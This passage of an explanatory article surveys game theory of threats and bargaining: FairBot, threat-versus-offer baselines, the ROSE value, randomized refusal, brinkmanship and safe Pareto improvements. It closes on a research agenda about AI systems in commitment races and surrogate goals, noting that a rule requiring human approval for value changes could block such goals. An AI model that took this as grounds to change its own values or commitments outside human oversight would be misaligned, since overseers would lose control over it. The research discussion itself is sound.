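One alternative is to simulate the opponent's program, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's action. Eventually one program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, which ends the chain. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe programs of this type as relatively robust, because they respond the same way to any two opponents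 that behave alike.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

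A FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will. When two FairBots meet, mutual defection therefore looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles which one happens. It says that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

1. Let the statement be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

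2. If the statement has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone can verify this from FairBot's code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.

3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

4. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

The result still holds if the two programs use different programming languages and, to some extent, different axioms. It also holds when each program searches only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 5, because FairBot can't prove that such a program will cooperate.

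FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 5 when it could get 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

In the blackmail game, players who act on proofs about each other can reach either equilibrium. Suppose the blackmailer holds back if he can prove that the victim will refuse, and she refuses if she can prove that he will hold back. By the same argument, he holds back and she is ready to refuse. But suppose he threatens if he can prove that she will pay, and she pays if she can prove that he will threaten. Then he threatens and she pays. She could prevent this threat by submitting "always refuse", since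 he could no longer prove that she will pay, but that would not stop a program that always threatens.

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that in games with more than one good outcome, programs like theirs still face a coordination or bargaining problem, and that the method gives no guidance on how to solve it. No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program's code. They describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. Somebody could also write a program that attacks anyone who refuses extortion.

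They also call the setting artificial, because it depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly on extremely long calculations. In their view, their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

### Where threats end and offers begin

Agents who all want to refuse threats and accept offers still need to know which is which. Both usually have the form "do this, or I'll do something you like less". To classify a proposal, one compares what happens if the other side says no with some baseline. If refusing leaves that side worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. At least three baselines seem plausible:

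- the status quo, or what happens if nobody does anything unusual
- what would have happened if the proposer didn't exist
- what the proposer would have done without any hope of influencing the other side.

The blackmailer makes a threat by all three tests. The victim would be better off if he kept quiet or had never existed, and he would have no reason to harm her if he didn't hope to be paid.

A strike is harder to classify. Suppose a factory earns 100 a day when its workers come in and nothing when they don't. It pays them 60 in total and keeps 40. The workers demand 70 and will otherwise stay at home, although they could earn at most 50 elsewhere.

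Judged against the status quo, the workers' demand for 70 is a threat, because the factory would go from earning 40 to earning nothing if they stopped work. But if their contract expired last night, the status quo may be that nobody works, and then they are offering their labour for 70. The demand is also an offer by the second baseline, because the factory would earn nothing if the workers had never existed.

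The workers' announcement is a threat by the third baseline. They would rather work for 60 than take 50 elsewhere, so they would strike only to influence the factory. If they could earn 65 elsewhere, they would leave anyway, and their announcement would be what Schelling calls a warning. The factory is also making a threat. It would rather pay 70 and keep 30 than close, so it refuses to pay 70 only to keep wages down. If both sides refuse all such threats, the factory closes and they lose the 50 a day they could have shared.

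In a LessWrong discussion of what "blackmail" means, one participant noted that when firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. Both accusations can be correct under the third baseline.

Whether a refusal to sell counts as a threat depends on the baseline. A baker will throw away a loaf unless someone pays at least $3 for it, and a customer values it at $5. If she walks away, she has no loaf, just as in the status quo and in a world without the baker, so by those two baselines he is making an offer. The third baseline is what he would do if he couldn't influence what she paid. He would then take one cent rather than throw the loaf away, so by this baseline he is threatening to waste it.

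| | Compared with the status quo | Compared with the proposer not existing | Compared with what the proposer would otherwise do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Strike during a contract | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Refusal to sell a baked loaf for under $3 | Offer | Offer | Threat |

Each baseline also has some implications that few people would accept. Suppose a landowner's dam saves a farmer 10 a year in flood damage, and he threatens to burn down her barn, worth 5, unless she pays him. Even without the barn, she would be better off than if he had never existed, so his threat counts as an offer under the second baseline.

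In another case from the discussion, a stranger demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. The child is already drowning and would drown if the stranger weren't there, so the first two baselines classify the demand as an offer, though it seems like blackmail. Someone suggested that the baseline should be what the stranger ought to do. That fits the case well, but agents would then have to agree on morality before they could agree on what counts as a threat.

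The third baseline handles the stranger and the landowner better. A decent stranger would have saved the child anyway, so his demand is a threat, while one who didn't care would be selling a service. But this baseline gives people a reason to change what they want. If the blackmailer could make himself enjoy ruining people, he would ruin them even with no hope of payment, so his demand would count as an offer to refrain. One could answer that he acquired the taste only because he expected victims to respond to it. To check that, his victim has to work out what he would have wanted if he had expected her never to respond.

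Nesov, who started the discussion, doubted that "blackmail" describes a property of the situation. Once a threat has arrived, the baseline is something that didn't happen, and he saw no principled reason to prefer one imagined alternative over another. He suspected that people call something blackmail when their intuition tells them not to cooperate. If so, anyone following the advice to refuse blackmail relies mostly on that intuition to decide what to refuse. Another participant thought Nesov might be looking for a definition that would make resisting blackmail rational, and feared that none exists.

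A different approach is to ask what each response encourages. One participant said he wants traders to pick him and threateners to pick somebody else. On this view, a proposal is a threat if the recipient would have been better off had the proposer known in advance that the recipient wouldn't respond. This test is close to Yudkowsky's rule, and it requires a prediction of what the proposer would have done but no natural baseline.

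That prediction may depend on how far ahead one looks. If the baker knows that his customer will never pay more than a cent, he will sell her today's loaf for a cent but won't bake her one tomorrow. In the strike, both sides would benefit from a reputation for never giving way. Each would then classify the other's position as a threat, and they would be playing Chicken again.

### The ROSE value

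Agents could adopt a rule for dividing gains that takes little account of threats, instead of classifying each proposal. A LessWrong contributor proposed one such rule in 2022, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. The simplest version is for two players who can pay each other money.

1. One player goes first. He commits to an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that makes their combined payoff largest. The other must do at least as well as she would by simply responding in her own interest.

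2. The second player then proposes the combination of actions with the largest total payoff overall. She guarantees the first player what he would have had from step 1 and keeps the rest.

3. The players repeat the calculation with the order reversed, and each gets the average of the two results.

If *T* is the largest total payoff, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are what players 1 and 2 each get when they go first, then player 1's ROSE value is *T*/2 + (*E*₁ − *E*₂)/2.

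Suppose the blackmailer can either keep quiet, which gives both sides 0, or reveal the secret, which gives him −1 and the victim −5. The victim's only choice is whether to pay him. Keeping quiet is better for the blackmailer whoever goes first, so both ROSE values are 0 and the victim pays nothing.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, the preceding post in the series, discusses an older rule called the CoCo value. Under this rule, the players imagine a fight in which each tries to maximize their own payoff minus the other's. Each then gets half of *T* plus half of their lead in that fight. The blackmailer would finish 4 ahead by revealing the secret, so the victim pays him 2. If revealing it would lower her payoff by 50 instead of 5, she would pay him 24.5. He therefore gains under the CoCo value by finding worse things to do to her, while the ROSE value still gives him nothing.

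The proposal's author proved that when one player can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. Each player must get at least what they can guarantee themselves, and the players together must waste nothing. Duplicate actions must make no difference, and extra actions must never hurt the player who can act. Finally, neither player may gain from having a button that destroys the other's payoff without reducing their own.

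The rule is less favorable to the baker. If he can only hand over the loaf or throw it away, and the customer can only pay, his ROSE value is 0 and she gets the loaf for nothing or a token cent. A commenter asked how an honest baker could then make a profit, and suggested settling the price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker can then choose not to bake, so the customer has to pay him at least $1.

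The result also depends on how one describes the sale. If the loaf changes hands only when both sides name the same price, the customer can hold out too, and the ROSE value splits the difference at $2.50. Both descriptions fit the same shop, so choosing a baseline now means choosing which moves to include in the game.

A similar change helps the blackmailer. In the table of policies above, his threat is conditional, because it harms the victim only if she refuses. If he goes first, he commits to the threat and gets 2. If she goes first, she commits to refusing, he holds back, and both get 0. The ROSE value averages the two orders, which in effect decides who moves logically first by a coin toss, so she pays him 1. He still gains from the threat, but the payment stays the same if the threatened harm rises from 5 to 50.

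The author acknowledged that the ROSE value still rewards conditional threats, though in proportion to what the threatener gains from them and not to the harm they would do. The author later reported finding another candidate that provably avoids this problem, but said it needed much more work. Another difficulty is that games in which players can't pay each other can have several ROSE solutions. The author suggested that players bargain again over which one to use, with each round leaving less to argue about. A commenter replied that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything to win whatever was still in dispute.

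## Can an agent refuse unfair demands without risking ruin?

A driver who never yields gives others no reason to commit against him, but he gets −100 whenever somebody commits anyway. In his reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky suggested refusing only some of the time as a way around this problem.

### Accepting with a probability

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game thinks a fair split of the ten dollars is five each, but the proposer demands six. She accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages just under five dollars, so he would have done slightly better by asking for five. A responder who refuses every unfair demand deters him equally well, but she gets nothing if he makes one anyway.

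| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with a probability just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

Yudkowsky explained the rule in a story about children dividing sweets. The children leave a wider margin for larger demands, so a greedier player does worse on average. If the responder accepts a demand for six dollars 82 percent of the time, the proposer averages $4.92. If she accepts a demand for seven dollars 69 percent of the time, he averages $4.83. She isn't trying to punish him, since he may honestly have a different idea of what is fair. If their ideas differ only slightly, they rarely fail to agree.

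In Chicken, the fair result is to let a shared coin flip decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve with probability 0.97. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, so he would have done better with the coin. The other driver averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving but far better than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

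The same calculation works for other games. Suppose the other side gets *F* from the fair outcome, *W* if the agent yields, and *L* if the agent refuses. If the agent yields with probability *y*, the other side gets *yW* + (1 − *y*)*L* on average, which is less than *F* as long as *y* is below (*F* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

| Demand | *F* | *W* | *L* | Yield with a probability just under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
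| Six dollars out of ten | 5 | 6 | 0 | 83% |
| Going straight in Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 97% |
| Blackmail that costs the blackmailer 1 to carry out | 0 | 2 | −1 | 33% |
| Blackmail that costs the blackmailer 50 to carry out | 0 | 2 | −50 | 96% |

The formula depends on how much a refusal hurts the other side, not on the agent's own losses. In the original blackmail game, a refusal hurts the blackmailer very little, so the victim can pay only a third of the time, and she loses about 4 on average once he has threatened her. If he would lose 50 by carrying out the threat, she can pay 96 percent of the time and loses only about 2.1.

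The rule therefore gives little protection against somebody who loses little by ruining others. In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. If revealing it would also cost him a dollar, the victim can pay at most half the time under the rule, so she faces at least an even chance of ruin.

Paying a third of the time makes refusal somewhat safer when some threateners are unconditional. It lowers a victim's loss from 5 to 4 when she meets one, and so raises the share of unconditional threateners above which she would do better to always pay from 40 percent to 50 percent.

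### What the rule requires

The agent has to know the other side's payoffs. Suppose the committed driver's payoff from a crash is −50, not −100, but the other driver still yields 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then averages 3.35, so he gains by committing. This gives him a reason to exaggerate how much a crash would hurt him, whereas a driver in Chicken usually wants to seem unafraid of one. A LessWrong contributor who extended Yudkowsky's rule to other games in 2024 advised an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which in Chicken exposes the agent to the −100 crash again.

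The other side must also believe that the agent will follow its random device. When the device tells a driver to go straight at somebody who can't swerve, he would much rather ignore it. A timeless agent is supposed to obey anyway, but others need evidence that it will, and a 3 percent chance of refusal is hard to observe. An agent that refuses 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of yielding a hundred times in a row.

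Finally, refusing some of the time works only if the other side responds to incentives. If the other driver would have committed no matter what he expected, refusing 3 percent of the time lowers the agent's average payoff by 2.97 without deterring him.

### Wei Dai's boulder

The 2024 proposal applied the rule even to a stone with "Threat" written on it. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that somebody who sees only a stone doesn't know its payoffs, so under the proposal they shouldn't give in. Yet a driver should swerve if a boulder rolls toward his car, or if an animal that can't model his thoughts runs at him. If agents yield in such cases, others have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling anyone in detail. Dai also asked for a precise decision theory behind the rule, a complaint he also made under Kokotajlo's post.

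The proposal's author replied that the stone stood for a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. An agent should swerve for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll. A person who poses as a boulder because he expects drivers to swerve is making a threat, and so is whoever put up the rock with "Hawk" painted on it.

This reply helps a driver who knows where the boulder came from. Suppose he can't tell, and he loses 100 if he hits any boulder. If he swerves 97 percent of the time, each natural boulder leaves him 2.97 worse off on average than if he always swerved. Each person he deters from posing as a boulder tosses the coin instead, which gives the driver 2 instead of −1. His rule is therefore better than always swerving only if people who would pose as boulders are at least about as common as real boulders. When they are rarer, he should always swerve,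 even though the few who pose as boulders will gain from it.

### Threats in small steps

Threateners can use probability too. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), the economists Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin show how a blackmailer can make his threat credible without binding himself. They consider a blackmailer who can take a visible step that might lead to disaster but probably won't.

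Suppose exposing a secret would cost the blackmailer 1 a year and the victim 5 a year from then on. He demands 2 a year. If he can only reveal everything or nothing, she refuses and he drops the demand. Now suppose he can publish a hint that has a 10 percent chance of exposing the secret.

1. The victim stops paying.

2. If the blackmailer does nothing, she concludes that he never will, and he gets nothing from then on.

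3. If he publishes a hint, he risks losing 1 a year, but there is a 90 percent chance that the secret survives and she resumes paying. That is worth 1.7 a year on average, so he publishes it.

4. She knows he will keep publishing hints until she pays. After 22 of them, the chance of exposure is about 90 percent. She therefore pays, and he never has to publish any.

The blackmailer can demand almost as much as the victim would lose from exposure. Schwarz and Sonin conclude that a country with conventional weapons may be able to extract more than one that has only nuclear weapons, because conventional weapons can do harm in small amounts. Similarly, a manager who can impose minor penalties has more power over a worker than one who can only fire him.

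Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing the letters would have made him a despised traitor in both countries, so the court at first dismissed his demands. He then published a pamphlet containing small extracts and vague hints. The English might have guessed from it that he had the letters and tried to steal them, so France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

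The method fails if the threatener can do harm only a limited number of times. He would gain nothing by using his last opportunity, so the victim wouldn't pay to prevent it. The same reasoning then applies to the opportunity before it, and so on back to the first.

Even when the blackmailer has unlimited opportunities, the victim may not have to pay. If she never pays, no matter what he does, his best choice is never to publish a hint, and if he never publishes one, she has no reason to pay. This no-extortion equilibrium is subgame perfect, unlike the one in which the blackmailer had bound himself. But there are also equilibria in which the threatener takes a dangerous step every few years even though the victim is paying, because he would lose his credibility if he stopped.

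### When both sides think they are being fair

Yudkowsky's rule depends on what the agent thinks is fair, and people can sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice and Bob have twelve dollars to divide and get nothing if they don't agree. Alice values every dollar equally. Bob wants a six-dollar ticket and has no use for more money than that.

John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Here, each player gets six dollars, for a product of 36, compared with 32 for an eight-four split in Alice's favour. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rival solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Alice could have gained twelve dollars and Bob six, so she gets eight and he gets four, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

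If Alice holds out for eight dollars and Bob for six, they are certain to get nothing. Yudkowsky's rule reduces this risk:

| Who proposes | Proposed split (Alice, Bob) | Chance of no agreement | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $8, $4 | 25% | $6 | $3 |
| Bob | $6, $6 | 33% | $4 | $4 |

Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting $12 and get nothing if they disagree. Bob thinks Alice should get $6, so he accepts her demand for $8 just under three quarters of the time, which keeps her average from that demand just below $6. Alice thinks Bob should get $4, so she accepts his demand for $6 just under two thirds of the time, which keeps his average just below $4. If a coin flip decides who proposes, they fail to agree about 29 percent of the time, and Alice averages about $5 and Bob about $3.50.

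Either would have done better by adopting the other's standard. Alice would have received six dollars under Bob's, and Bob four under Alice's. But if Bob accepted any standard that Alice seemed to believe in, she could invent one that gave her eleven. Bob's refusals remove her reason to do this. Both lose little from the refusals when their honest standards are close. If Alice had asked for $6.50 instead of $8, Bob would have refused only 8 percent of the time.

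Yudkowsky had suggested another method in 2013. An agent can accept terms it considers unfair, as long as the other side gets less than it would under terms the agent considers fair. Bob would let Alice have just under six dollars, and Alice would let Bob have just under four, so they can agree to take those amounts and throw away the remaining two dollars. Both do better than they would by refusing at random, and they always agree. But they need a way to verify that the two dollars are gone.

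People often refuse unfair offers in experiments. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. They rejected fewer offers when the share was larger and when there was more money to divide. According to a 2003 survey by Colin Camerer, responders reject offers below about a fifth of the money roughly half the time. A proposer who tries to keep eight dollars out of ten therefore averages about four, less than he would probably get from an even split.

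If some people always reject an offer of two dollars and others always accept it, a proposer who can't tell them apart faces a probability of refusal even though no responder randomizes. But the experiments involve modest sums, and the lower rejection rates at higher stakes suggest that people may be less willing to refuse when they have a lot to lose.

### Commitments that come back

Another LessWrong contributor proposed a way to make simultaneous commitments less dangerous. Under this "boomerang" protocol, a driver who throws out his steering wheel gets one chance to catch it as it flies back.

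The protocol needs a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent commits. It has three basic rules.

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
- Before the delay ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It submits the decision in coded form and reveals it later. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent can't use it to put pressure on others.
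- An agent's final decision can depend on somebody else's only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

In the proposal's example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −20. Both get −100 if they crash. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash, but under the proposal Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice can't make her decision depend on his, so she keeps her commitment and he swerves.

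An additional rule lets them look for a better outcome in the meantime. Bob might offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, declare publicly that she is braver, and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. Under the rule, Alice can make her withdrawal depend on Bob keeping this promise, even though it becomes binding later than hers.

The protocol doesn't end the race, because agents still gain by committing first. Its author wanted to confine the race to the start, so that speed would give no further advantage. The agent that commits second has time to notice the clash and back down, but it could refuse to build a ruthless reputation. Agents might also commit outside the system, or an agent could announce its decision and pay a trusted third party to encode and submit it. As long as the third party kept the code secret, nobody could prove what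 had been submitted and cancel the commitment. The author thought the hardest part was getting everyone to use the system.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Some proposals reduce the harm from clashing demands without changing the demands themselves. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents will play that leaves none of them worse off, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), using the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert.

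| | Bobbesia sends its army | Bobbesia only defends itself |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland sends its army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland only defends itself | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country could also leave its army at home and either send its leader to claim the desert or give it up. But an unarmed country gets −5 against an armed one, which gets 5, so by default both raise armies. Each parliament appoints an expert commission to decide, and can't predict what the two commissions will choose.

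The parliaments give their commissions new instructions.

1. Each commission must leave the army at home. It can only send the leader or give up the desert.

2. If both leaders claim the desert, the parliaments penalize the commissions as if there had been a war. The commissions treat this outcome as −3 each, although it is really worth 1 to each country.

3. Each parliament gives these instructions only if the other does the same.

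The commissions now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices. If one would have sent an army and the other would have held back, the first gets the desert as before. If both would have sent armies, their leaders quarrel in the desert and nobody dies. The parliaments only need to assume that their commissions avoid options that are always worse and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

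If each commission claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, the countries would fight once in 16 encounters and average 0.75 each. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The parliaments don't have to know these probabilities or agree on what would be fair, though they would have to settle such questions before agreeing to toss a coin, because each might expect to win the desert outright.

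Ordinary Chicken has no spare harmless options like these. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose bringing in an outsider. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

The drivers write their moves on paper instead of driving. Whatever they write, they carry out an outcome worth 6 in total, then make payments so that each ends up with what the written moves would have given him. If both wrote "straight", each pays until he is at −9, and the outsider receives the 24 they pay in total. The outsider buys the right to this money in advance. If he expects each driver to write "straight" one time in six, the right is worth 2/3, and the drivers split the price. They can't keep the 24 themselves, because then they would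 have less reason to avoid writing "straight".

This sale raises the drivers' expected total from 5.33 to 6, the highest possible. But it requires payments that hurt as much as a crash, and there may be no such payments if the crash would be fatal.

A safe Pareto improvement makes conflict less harmful but doesn't end the race to commit first. Aliceland's commission still gains if it can commit to claiming the desert before Bobbesia's does. The countries may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

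### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, published plans for further work on these improvements. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) starts from a commitment race. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until it is too late. Each could have promised to withdraw if the demands clashed, but might have feared that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

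One remedy is for the systems to keep their demands and agree to accept the result of a simulated war if those demands conflict. Another is for a potential victim to give its successor a "surrogate goal", which is something the victim doesn't itself value, such as keeping a worthless token from being destroyed. The successor gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as it would have to threats against the victim's real interests. If destroying the token is slightly easier for the threatener, he threatens that instead. If the successor then refuses and he destroys the token, the victim loses nothing it originally cared about.

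Agents may still decline such an arrangement. DiGiovanni worries that a side that expects conflict to be less damaging will demand more. In the earlier game of committing or waiting, the drivers averaged 1.91 in the equilibrium where both randomized. If a crash meant losing only 10 instead of 100, they would commit early 25 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, and their average would fall to 1.25. If they had kept committing early only 3 percent of the time, the milder crashes would have raised their average to 1.99.

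DiGiovanni therefore wants agents to make the same demands they would make if the other side weren't taking part. He also considers a stricter condition, under which an agent must demand what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60 percent, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known this, meets only the first condition.

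An agent may also fear that others will refuse to take part and bargain harder against it. Joining or refusing may signal how aggressive an agent is, according to a later article listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that make their usual demands and, if these clash, propose a less harmful outcome. For example, two systems that would otherwise end a dispute with a doomsday device could agree to fight without it. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

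These conditions are demanding. The agents must choose their programs independently, be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and not expect to be punished for taking part. DiGiovanni thinks the main argument may survive if one agent commits first, but says this needs checking. Being able to inspect programs might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

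DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers will rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda includes tests of whether current models recommend hasty commitments of this kind.

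DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that fixes its demands first may ask for too much, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect it from the consequences. If it adopts the goal first, whoever sets the demands will care about the threats those demands provoke.
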